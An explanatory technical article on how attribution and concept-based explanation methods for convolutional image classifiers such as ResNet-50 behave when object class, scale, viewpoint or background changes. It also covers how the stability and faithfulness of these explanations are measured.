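# Explanations of convolutional image classifiers when object class, scale, viewpoint or background changes

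## Image classifiers, their explanations and the four kinds of change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as flamingo, fire truck or T-shirt. Convolutional neural networks compute these scores using millions of weights learned from labelled photographs. Reading the weights reveals almost nothing about why a particular picture was classified as a flamingo, which is what explanation methods try to show. An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel or region by its importance to one class score. A concept-based explanation uses concepts a person can name, such as stripes or wheels, and identifies them from the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute before the final scores.

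An explanation can change even when the classifier's output does not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) shows this with FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The researchers added a border of ten black pixels on every side and shifted the garments within the larger frame. Their network treats the picture as if its opposite edges touched and averages over all positions before it assigns a class, so shifting a T-shirt left the probability of "T-shirt" exactly the same. A faithful explanation map would have moved with the shirt. The map from Gradient SHAP, a standard method, did not just move but changed, because Gradient SHAP compares the picture with randomly drawn reference pictures that do not move with the shirt.

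Results are less clear for photographs and larger networks. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) rotated pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the explanation map of each rotated picture with the original map turned by the same angle. The network's confidence in the right class barely changed, but the correlation between the two maps fell steeply. However, the network may not compute its answer from the same parts of the object at every angle.

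### From pixels to class scores

That rotation experiment used ResNet-50, which He, Zhang, Ren and Sun introduced in 2016 and which appears in much of the research on this subject. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid called the feature map. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, so each filter holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and the layer produces 64 feature maps. Because the same weights apply everywhere, moving an edge in the picture moves the response in the feature map. After a convolution the network usually applies a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

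The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. ResNet-50's first layer has a stride of 2, so it outputs grids of 112 by 112. A max-pooling layer then keeps only the largest number in each 3-by-3 window. Its stride is also 2, according to the layer-by-layer listing in *Food Recipe Recommendation Based on Ingredients Detection Using Deep Learning* (2022), so the grids shrink to 56 by 56. Sixteen residual blocks follow in four stages. Each block runs three convolutions and adds its input to the result, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable. The grid shrinks to 28, then 14, then 7 positions a side, while the number of feature maps grows to 2,048.

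What remains is simple arithmetic. The network averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over its 49 positions, as the layer shapes in *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) show, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores. If Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ the weight that connects it to the class in question, the score is

S = b + Σₖ wₖ × average(Aₖ),

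where b is a constant. A function called softmax then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. This means that the probability of "flamingo" can fall because the score for "ibis" rose, with the flamingo score itself unchanged.

ResNet-50 is slightly more sensitive to shifts than the clothing network, even though averaging discards position. Neighbouring cells of its last grid are 32 input pixels apart, so an object that moves by five pixels falls differently across the cells and the activations change a little. The clothing network avoids this because it has a stride of 1 throughout.

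### Attribution methods

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) sort most attribution methods into two groups. Propagation methods start from the class score and work back through the layers to the pixels, which takes little compute but requires access to the inside of the network. Perturbation methods alter the picture, run the network again and record how the score changes. They work on any classifier but need many runs. Below, S(x) is the score of the class being explained for the picture x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

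The plain gradient is the simplest propagation method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to map the importance of each pixel in an image for a given class. The importance of pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score S would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. This sensitivity can miss a pixel on which the score depends heavily. For example, a toy network with one input x and output min(x, 1) has zero gradient at x = 2 because the output has levelled off, although reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Input times gradient, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, is closer to a contribution, but it is also zero in this example. It also gives no importance to any pixel whose value is zero, even if the score depends on that pixel.

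Integrated gradients repair this fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information (for pictures it can be a black image), and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the picture:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the toy network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the rest, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that any two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular set of such axioms, but *Local Additive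 Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black tyre gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there.

Gradient maps tend to be grainy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results.

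Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only in how they pass signals back through the rectifiers. The ordinary gradient passes back wherever the rectifier's input was positive in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) devised deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show what excites a given feature map. It passes back only positive signals, regardless of the rectifier's input in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, though it is often a much crisper picture.

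Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Each unit j in a layer passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight between i and j. The basic rule becomes erratic when the denominator is near zero, and there are several variants. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, and another rule counts only positive contributions. Practitioners usually combine rules, one for the convolutional layers and another for the last layers; Tětková and Hansen tested three such composites. LRP works on the network's wiring as well as on the function it computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it for this reason among the methods that violate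 implementation invariance, and lists SmoothGrad among those that satisfy it.

Grad-CAM stops well short of the pixels. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), with αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ.

In ResNet-50, the score formula above gives this gradient as wₖ/49 at every position, so Grad-CAM splits the class score into its 49 local parts and drops the negative ones. This is the older class activation map (CAM), which exists only for networks that end in such an average. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) describes Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM. To make the heatmap, the software enlarges Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 result to the size of the picture, so a smooth blob may come from only two or three numbers.

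Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method to explain. It covers a square of the picture, records how far the score or probability of the class drops, then moves the square and repeats. Zeiler and Fergus used it in their 2013 paper. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) applied it to a network that was supposed to identify individual whales by their callosities, the rough patches of skin on the head, and found that the resulting map of these drops also marked water and splashes.

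LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are clusters of adjoining pixels with similar colour or texture. It hides random subsets of them and records the class score of each resulting picture. It then fits a linear model, score ≈ w₀ + Σ wₛzₛ, where zₛ is 1 if superpixel s is present and 0 if it is hidden. Pictures closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights wₛ are the explanation. Chockler and colleagues stress that the explanation depends heavily on the division into superpixels, which LIME does not refine afterwards. If a superpixel contains part of the object and part of the wall behind it, both parts get the same weight.

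Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a picture, the members are pixels or regions. If regions are added to an empty picture one by one, adding region i changes the score by S(A ∪ i) − S(A), where A is the set of regions already in place. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. An exact calculation for only 49 regions would require 2⁴⁹ pictures, more than 560 trillion, so every practical method approximates the values. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Gradient SHAP, the method used in the shifted T-shirt example, averages gradients between the picture and random baselines, much like integrated gradients, which uses a single fixed baseline.

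### Concept activation vectors

An attribution map marks a region of an image but does not identify which feature of that region mattered to the classifier. If it marks a zebra's flank, for example, the reader cannot tell whether the stripes or the outline of the body mattered. Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors in 2018 to answer this kind of question, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) restates the procedure.

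The user collects a set of pictures that show a concept, say stripes, and a set of random pictures, then runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) v is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the striped side. Nicolson and colleagues report that these classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate.

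To relate the concept to a class, split the network at the chosen layer into a first part g, which turns the picture into activations, and a second part h, which turns activations into the score of the class. The directional derivative

D(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v

is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the class score for picture x. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of pictures of the class for which D(x) is positive. If that is so for 83 zebra photographs out of 100, the TCAV score of stripes for zebra is 0.83. Only the sign of the derivative enters the count, so a concept with a minute but consistent influence scores as high as one with a large influence. A statistical test against vectors for random sets of pictures guards against concepts that would do no better than chance. The score belongs to a layer as well as to a class, and the same concept can score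 differently one layer further on.

### The four kinds of change

The class being explained can change in two ways. The user may ask about another score for the same picture, for instance "cat" where the first map was for "dog", or the picture may change and the top prediction with it. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) show an example of the second case in *COSE*. ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a flamingo correctly, but after the picture is altered it returns "ibis", with a Grad-CAM map that emphasises other parts. The two cases are easy to confuse because most software explains the top prediction by default. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021) trains networks to give matching Grad-CAM maps for a picture and its altered copies. It computes every map for the top class of the original picture, even if the altered copy has a different top class, so that the maps being compared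 explain the same class.

Scale is the size of the object in the frame. Resizing the picture and then filling or cropping the margin changes only the number of pixels the object occupies. Moving the camera closer changes both the scale and the perspective.

Viewpoint changes can be divided in a similar way. In-plane rotation turns the picture like a photograph on a table. Apart from the corners and some blurring, every pixel in the new picture has a counterpart in the old one, so one can rotate the new explanation map back and compare it with the original point by point. Out-of-plane rotation turns the object itself, or moves the camera around or above it. This reveals some surfaces and hides others, so part of the object can't be compared point by point. A sideways shift, as with the T-shirt, allows the same comparison as in-plane rotation.

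The background, or context, is every pixel outside the object's segmentation mask, the outline that separates the object from the rest of the image. An experimenter can replace the background with one from another photograph, black it out, or keep the scene but degrade it with fog or noise.

In ordinary photographs, these changes occur together. A distant car looks smaller than one in a close-up, has more road around it and usually shows a different side. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) separates the factors using 2,618 three-dimensional models of objects from 560 ImageNet classes and rendering software that controls nine factors independently. Camera distance sets the scale, azimuth and elevation (the position around and above the object) produce out-of-plane changes, and roll produces in-plane rotation. The background is a uniform colour with adjustable hue and saturation,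 which allows exact control but leaves out the content of real scenes.

### Two possible causes of a changed map

Suppose the map for a car moves from the wheels to the roof when the camera rises. The score may now depend on the roof, because the wheels are partly hidden or because the filters that respond to wheels respond less from that angle. The map then reflects a real change in what the model uses to classify the car. It is equally possible that the score depends on the same parts as before and the explanation method produced the difference, and comparing the two maps can't show which is true.

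There is plenty of evidence that these changes affect the classifier itself. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) rendered familiar objects in poses that the network Inception-v3 classified correctly and then changed one parameter at a time. Rotating an object by as little as 8.02 degrees, moving it sideways by 2 pixels or changing the area of its bounding box by 5.4% could produce a wrong label. Inception-v3 is an old network, but newer ones have the same problem. Across the 20 networks that Galella and colleagues tested, 15 of them convolutional, camera distance and elevation were consistently the main causes of failure. Changing the background also lowers accuracy. In Adhikari and Mopuri's tests, ResNet-50 reached 95.9% accuracy on original photographs and between 82.1 and 89.6% when the same objects were placed on backgrounds from other photographs. The loss was smallest when the new background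 came from the same class. Networks that lose accuracy in this way probably do not always base their remaining correct answers on the same evidence as before.

The explanation method itself can also cause an explanation to change. Several methods introduce something from outside the network that need not move with the object. Occlusion tests place squares on a fixed grid, so a wheel that one square covered completely may straddle two squares after a small shift. A new background gives LIME new superpixels, some of which may include a strip of the object. The noise in SmoothGrad and the sampled subsets in LIME are random, so two runs on the same picture can differ slightly. With a black baseline, a method treats a dark car in a dark street quite differently from the same car in snow.

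If the map changes but the label does not, the map is not necessarily wrong. In *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018), the network VGG16 correctly labels two photographs of huskies, and the map marks the ears and nose in one and the eye in the other. All of these are features of a husky, and the network may well have used different ones to reach the same label. Comparisons between networks are just as ambiguous. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined networks of several architectures that predict how authentic people judge images to be. For one attribution method, the maps of different architectures had an average correlation near zero. A network's outputs therefore do not determine its map, and there is no known correct map against which to check a suspicious one.

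A stable map also does not prove that the classifier's reasoning is stable. Adhikari and Mopuri show a photograph of a sofa by the water for which ResNet-50's top predictions match the scene (lakeside, coast), while the Grad-CAM map for the top class highlights the sofa. Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence, or the cells over the sofa may carry information about the shore, since each cell of the last grid draws on an area far wider than its own 32-pixel square. Tětková and Hansen cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel which found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution depend little on the network and partly reconstruct the picture. Such maps will turn with the image even if they reveal little about the classifier.

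Crabbé and van der Schaar could tell whether the network or the explanation method was at fault because they had built a network whose output a shift cannot affect. With ResNet-50, the experimenter has to test the explanation by altering pixels. Tětková and Hansen used pixel flipping, which blacks out the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how far the probability of the class falls. For the car seen from above, one would black out the roof and the wheels in turn. If the evidence has really moved, blacking out the roof should now lower the network's confidence more than blacking out the wheels. But Daroya and colleagues object that unnatural alterations produce images unlike those on which the network was trained. A car with a black patch for a roof is such an image, so some of the fall may come from the patch.

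## What a stable explanation should do, and how stability is scored

The shifted T-shirt was a clean test because the shift could not affect the network's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar generalize this case, starting with a group of transformations that leave the classifier's output unchanged, such as all shifts of a picture that wraps around at its edges. A group includes doing nothing, an inverse for every transformation, and the result of any two transformations carried out in a row. Let x be a picture, T one of these transformations, Tx the transformed picture and e(x) the explanation for x. The explanation is invariant if e(Tx) = e(x) for every T and x, and equivariant if e(Tx) = Te(x) for every T and x.

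An attribution map should be equivariant, because the important pixels move when the picture moves. A list of the concepts present in a picture should be invariant, since a zebra keeps its stripes in an upside-down photograph. Real explanations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how close they come:

Inv(e, x) = average over all T of sim(e(Tx), e(x))

Equiv(e, x) = average over all T of sim(e(Tx), Te(x)).

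For maps, sim is the cosine similarity a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the two do not overlap. Multiplying every score in a map by ten doesn't change sim. This is deliberate, because only the relative importance of the pixels matters. For yes-or-no concepts, sim is the share of answers that agree. If the group has too many transformations to test them all, a random sample gives an estimate.

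In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the condition for maps as an approximate equality, with the same class on both sides. They add that a faithful map should violate this condition if the network has switched to other evidence. A low Equiv score therefore counts against the explanation method only if the network is still using the same evidence.

### Why gradients move with the picture

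A wraparound shift, a quarter turn or a mirror reflection only rearranges the pixels. If x is the list of all pixel values, a permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column, describes the rearrangement. Suppose that S(Px) = S(x) for every picture x, where S is again the class score. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives

Pᵀ ∇S(Px) = ∇S(x),

where ∇S(Px) is the gradient at the transformed picture. The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so multiplying both sides by P gives

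∇S(Px) = P ∇S(x).

Transforming the picture transforms its gradient map in the same way. The same step works for any orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix whose transpose is its inverse.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients also require the transformation P to only rearrange pixels, because they multiply the gradient by pixel values. Rearranging two lists and then multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result as multiplying first and rearranging afterwards. Other orthogonal matrices mix the entries, so the two results differ. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline that the transformation leaves unchanged, Px′ = x′. An all-black picture meets this condition, and every point on the line from black to Px is then a rearranged copy of a point on the line from black to x. The proof in Crabbé and van der Schaar also covers perturbation methods that replace one pixel at a time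 with a baseline value.

### Nearly invariant networks

The derivation requires the score to be exactly invariant. Suppose instead that

S(x) = S₀(x) + 0.001 sin(1000x₁),

where S₀ is exactly invariant and x₁ is the value of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra term never exceeds 0.001 in either direction, so a transformation can change the score by at most 0.002. But the slope of the extra term is cos(1000x₁), which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the slope of S₀ at this pixel is 0.5, the gradient of S lies somewhere between −0.5 and 1.5. A change in x₁ of about 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture, is enough to go from one extreme to the other.

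Integrated gradients average over many points, but a small error term can distort them too. For example, with an error term of 0.001 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), a black baseline and a picture in which both pixels have the value 1, the error is zero all along the line from the baseline to the picture, yet it adds 1 to the first pixel's attribution and −1 to the second's. Completeness still holds because these two changes cancel out.

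Rectifiers have a similar effect in real networks, which contain no such sine waves. The score of a rectifier network is made of linear pieces that join without gaps, but the slope jumps wherever a rectifier switches on or off. Two pictures with nearly the same score can therefore lie on pieces with very different slopes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested how much this matters, using 500 test pictures from each of three image collections. For FashionMNIST, with its exactly invariant network, they tested ten horizontal and ten vertical positions, and the results agreed with the proofs. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which replaces pixel values with randomly chosen ones from other pictures, lost equivariance. Both use random baselines, which do not satisfy Px′ = x′. In five Gradient SHAP failures that they print, the cosine similarity between the expected and actual maps was only 0.06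 to 0.21.

The other two collections were CIFAR-100, with small photographs in 100 classes, and STL-10, with somewhat larger ones in ten. The networks for these two collections had an architecture that strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections, although training can weaken that invariance. The tests used only quarter turns and reflections, eight transformations in all, because a 45-degree turn would have added artefacts. The tests also excluded perturbation methods, which need roughly one run of the network per pixel.

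The attribution maps were much less equivariant than with the exactly invariant network. When Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked one network during training, its predictions stayed almost invariant, but the equivariance of the plain gradient fell sharply. Methods that use a baseline scored higher. Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran CINIC-10, a set of ImageNet pictures, through the STL-10 network. The average Equiv scores were 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift (which compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline) and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. They describe these scores as consistent with those on STL-10.

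A variant of the clothing network had the same problem. It had max-pooling layers and kept the positions in its last feature maps instead of averaging over them. Training on randomly shifted pictures made its predictions almost invariant to shifts, but did not make its attribution maps correspondingly equivariant.

The gradients of these networks really do differ between a picture and its mirror image, so none of this shows that the software computed them wrongly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses different parts of the object in each picture, because a gradient describes only what happens when pixel values change by a tiny amount.

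### Changes that do not rearrange pixels

These proofs do not cover most changes to an object. A shift loses pixels at one edge and brings in new ones at the other. After a rotation by 30 degrees, most new pixels fall between old ones, so their values are mixed from neighbouring pixels, and the corners leave the frame. The matrix for this rotation has several fractions in each row instead of a single 1, and it is not orthogonal.

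Resizing changes the number of pixels that show the object. Suppose each pixel of a small picture becomes a block of four equal pixels in a larger one, and a network that accepts both sizes gives both pictures the same score. By the chain rule, the four gradients in each block must add up to the gradient of the original pixel, but they can be divided in any way. All four could be equal, or one could equal the whole sum while the other three are zero. Even perfect invariance of the score to scale would therefore not determine the gradient map of the larger picture.

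When the viewpoint changes, no transformation T turns the old picture into the new one, because the new one shows surfaces that the old one lacks.

Changing only the background can change the object's part of the map, even though the object's pixels stay the same. If the score contains the product x₁x₂ of an object pixel x₁ and a background pixel x₂, the gradient for x₁ includes x₂, which changes with the background. Such interactions are normal in convolutional networks because their later layers combine object and background. The changed map can therefore correctly describe a network whose use of the object depends on its surroundings.

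### Local Lipschitz constants and sensitivity

Another way to measure stability needs no group of transformations, only small changes to the picture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation,

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum is over all pictures x′ in a small neighbourhood of x. A value of 5 means that some nearby picture changes the map by five times as much as the picture itself changed. Most explanation methods offer no gradient to guide the search for the worst x′, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial in light of the earlier ones. They allowed 200 trials per picture, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP.

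Such a search on a ResNet found a slightly altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looks the same as the original. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" was 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the two gradient maps were very different. A search for the worst case doesn't show how common such cases are. However, when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added ordinary random noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability hardly changed but the maps did, and the LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically. Across their experiments, perturbation methods tended to be less stable than gradient methods.

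The constant has two drawbacks for comparing methods. It depends on the units of the map, so a method that returns scores ten times smaller gets a constant ten times smaller. It also gives the best possible value, zero, to a method that returns the same map for every picture. Daroya and colleagues' COSE score guards against the second problem by also requiring the map to change when the prediction changes.

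The constant is also poorly suited to geometric changes. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel across the stripes turns every black pixel white, so the shifted copy lies far outside the neighbourhood, although a person would hardly notice the difference. The formula also compares e(x′) with e(x) without first moving the map e(x) to match the shifted picture.

Max-Sensitivity and Average-Sensitivity are similar measures that leave out the division by ‖x − x′‖. They take the largest and the average change in the map, respectively, over randomly chosen neighbours. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) uses both to measure robustness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the average as a more recent alternative to the largest deviation. The average is less affected by a single unusual neighbour, but it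 can hide a rare but serious failure.

These scores measure something different from Equiv. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared Max-Sensitivity with Equiv for a network that classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms. Examples with higher sensitivity tended to have lower equivariance, but the correlation ranged from −0.62 for integrated gradients to −0.23 for Feature Ablation, which replaces features with the baseline one at a time. A method can therefore score well on a noise test and still do badly when the input shifts.

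The sensitivity scores may also fail to detect an unstable explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating Stability Measures*, tested them on two cases where the correct score was known. In the first, a decision tree analysed synthetic pictures of simple shapes on textured backgrounds. The path through such a tree is itself the explanation, and both scores were correctly 0. In the second, random noise replaced both the explanation and the prediction. They expected a score of 1, for complete instability, but Max-Sensitivity was 0.011 and Average-Sensitivity was 0.010, which would indicate almost perfect stability.

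Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the result to how the scores define the neighbourhood, but the published formula does not fully explain it. Two independent noise maps of n pixels with a standard deviation of 1 should lie about √(2n) apart, or 141 for a 100 by 100 pixel image. The software may have rescaled the maps or used the same noise more than once. The test is good evidence against trusting a program's output, but weaker evidence against the formula. It would be sensible to test any stability score on random maps first.

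"Stability" also has another meaning in this literature. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. In that paper, LIME and SHAP explanations that overlapped heavily could have very different stability rates. This kind of stability concerns whether the selected features are enough to maintain the prediction, and does not involve rotations or new backgrounds.

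Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable if the network is not. They imagine a classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, which matters only in some pictures. Someone who wants to debug the classifier needs a map that includes the noise and changes with it, so a low stability score can be a good sign. The same score can be a bad sign for someone who wants to learn about the objects themselves, because a map that leaves out whatever the network uses only occasionally would serve them better.

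### Measuring the similarity of two maps

After a rotation or another large change, the result of comparing the two realigned maps depends on the measure of similarity.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's own average. The subtraction matters for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose scores are never negative. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, which looks like good agreement, but a Pearson correlation of about 0. The two measures differ little for maps whose positive and negative scores balance out.

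Rank correlation ranks the scores in each map from lowest to highest and computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Top-k overlap ignores even more, because it only measures what share of the k highest-scoring pixels the two maps have in common.

The next table shows how far these measures can disagree. It uses an invented map in which the object takes up a tenth of the picture. The object's pixels have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and all other pixels have scores between 0 and 0.01.

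| Change to the map | Cosine | Pearson | Rank correlation | Top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the scores outside the object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Shuffle the scores within the object | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Move the high scores to a separate area of the same size and shuffle the rest | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0 |

In the first row, rank correlation drops to 0.27 although nothing important has changed, because nine tenths of the ranks belong to pixels with scores near zero. The second row is more worrying for questions about objects, because all four measures stay high even though the order of importance within the object is now random. If importance moved from the wheels of a car to its roof, but all of the car kept fairly high scores, these measures would barely change. In the second row, the Pearson correlation inside the object's mask is about 0, so comparing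 only those pixels would reveal the change.

Ties are a further problem for top-k overlap. LIME gives every pixel of a superpixel the same weight, so the cut-off can fall in the middle of a superpixel, and which of its pixels count then depends on the sorting routine. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) discusses the same problem for networks that classify graphs, where equal scores make the top-k selection unstable. The choice of k also matters because it affects how much overlap to expect by chance, with two random selections of a tenth of the pixels sharing about a tenth of their members.

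Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on picture quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares their average, their contrast and their pattern within each window:

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)).

Here μ is the average of a map in the window, σ² its variance and σₐ_b the covariance of the two maps. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Because the comparison is local, SSIM can distinguish a map that keeps the shape of a wheel from one with the same scores scrambled. But where both maps are close to zero, the constants push the result towards 1, so if the object is small, two maps can get a high SSIM mostly because both are close to zero around it.

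All of these measures penalize grainy maps. A map of alternating light and dark columns has a Pearson correlation of −1 with itself after a sideways shift of one pixel, while a smooth Grad-CAM blob keeps a correlation close to 1. A comparison between methods therefore partly measures how smooth their maps are. Blurring all maps to the same degree before comparing them would reduce the advantage of smoother maps, but it would also remove fine detail.

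### Insertion and deletion tests

Similarity measures show that two maps differ, but not which of them matches what the network uses. Insertion and deletion tests are meant to check this. Deletion is pixel flipping with any baseline, not just black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class scores, and a low value is good because removing important pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Insertion starts with a baseline-only image and adds the real pixels, most important first, so a large area is good.

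The results of both tests depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced the deleted pixels with, for example, black, the average colour, random noise or shuffled pixels from the same area. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

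The problem exists even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting the first to zero changes the score by 0.3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 instead changes the score by an average of 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The second pixel is therefore more important when pixels are set to zero, but the first is more important when noise is added. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models with zero as the replacement, the best possible methods are input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages over many random masks. With uniform noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

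Insertion gave much more consistent rankings, but on average 80% of its score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this by comparing the network's internal activations for each partly replaced picture with those for the nearest ordinary picture. With deletion, most of the score came from fairly ordinary pictures, because the class score falls early, while most of the picture is still intact. Insertion may therefore rank methods consistently mainly because it measures how quickly each method makes the picture resemble the training data.

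They found no existing replacement that solved both problems. The replacements that removed more information also made the pictures more unusual. The network also confidently predicted a class for most of the blank pictures, so it did not treat them as blank.

Filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model does not help if the network relies on the background. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. Its map marks the snow, but the generative model replaces the snow with more snow. The classifier's score for "husky" therefore stays high, and the map fails the test even though it is correct.

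They propose computing, for each network, a replacement picture that sets the activations before the last layer to zero. This picture removed information with less distortion than the others, although they concede that the computation may not find the best one.

Comparing deletion scores before and after a change to the picture has the same weakness. If an object's deletion score gets worse on a new background, the map may have become less faithful, or the replaced pixels may stand out less. A conclusion is safer if it holds for black, noise and blurred patches than if it was tested with only one colour, though all of these replacements could share a bias.

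### Averaging over transformations

If an explanation method is not invariant, averaging can make it so. Crabbé and van der Schaar compute the explanation for every transformed copy of the picture and take the average:

e_inv(x) = average over all T of e(Tx).

Transforming x first only changes the order of the copies, so the average is the same. This is suitable for concepts, but on a heatmap it would smear the T-shirt across the frame. For heatmaps one has to move each map back before averaging:

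e_eq(x) = average over all T of T⁻¹e(Tx).

This average is equivariant. Replacing x with Ux, where U is another member of the group, changes each term to T⁻¹e(TUx). If V = TU, then T⁻¹ = UV⁻¹, so the term equals UV⁻¹e(Vx). V runs through the whole group as T does, so the new average is U applied to e_eq(x).

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches instead of sliding filters over it. The method makes copies of the picture with small random spatial transformations and random noise, computes an attribution for each copy, reverses the spatial transformation and averages the results. Grid patterns caused by the patches stay in place while the picture moves, so reversing the transformations misaligns them and they largely average out. Patterns caused by the strides in a convolutional network should average out in the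 same way, but *DAVE* was built around the layers of a transformer. Averaging over small transformations gives only approximate equivariance, because two small rotations in a row can add up to one outside the chosen range.

The computation needed grows with the number of transformations. The eight quarter turns and reflections require eight explanations per picture, and the 100 shifts in the FashionMNIST test require 100. If a single LIME explanation takes 1,000 runs of the network, averaging over 100 shifts takes 100,000. A smaller random sample takes less computation but leaves some of the instability. When Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged concept classifiers in this way, invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations and became perfect only when they used all of them.

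Averaging can also erase real differences. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend it only for networks that are themselves invariant, and prefer methods that don't need it. They describe the average as a single explanation for a family of equivalent pictures, but the pictures are not equivalent for ResNet-50. If the network recognises an upright car by its wheels and an upside-down car by its roof, the averaged map marks both parts at either angle, although the network uses only one of them each time.

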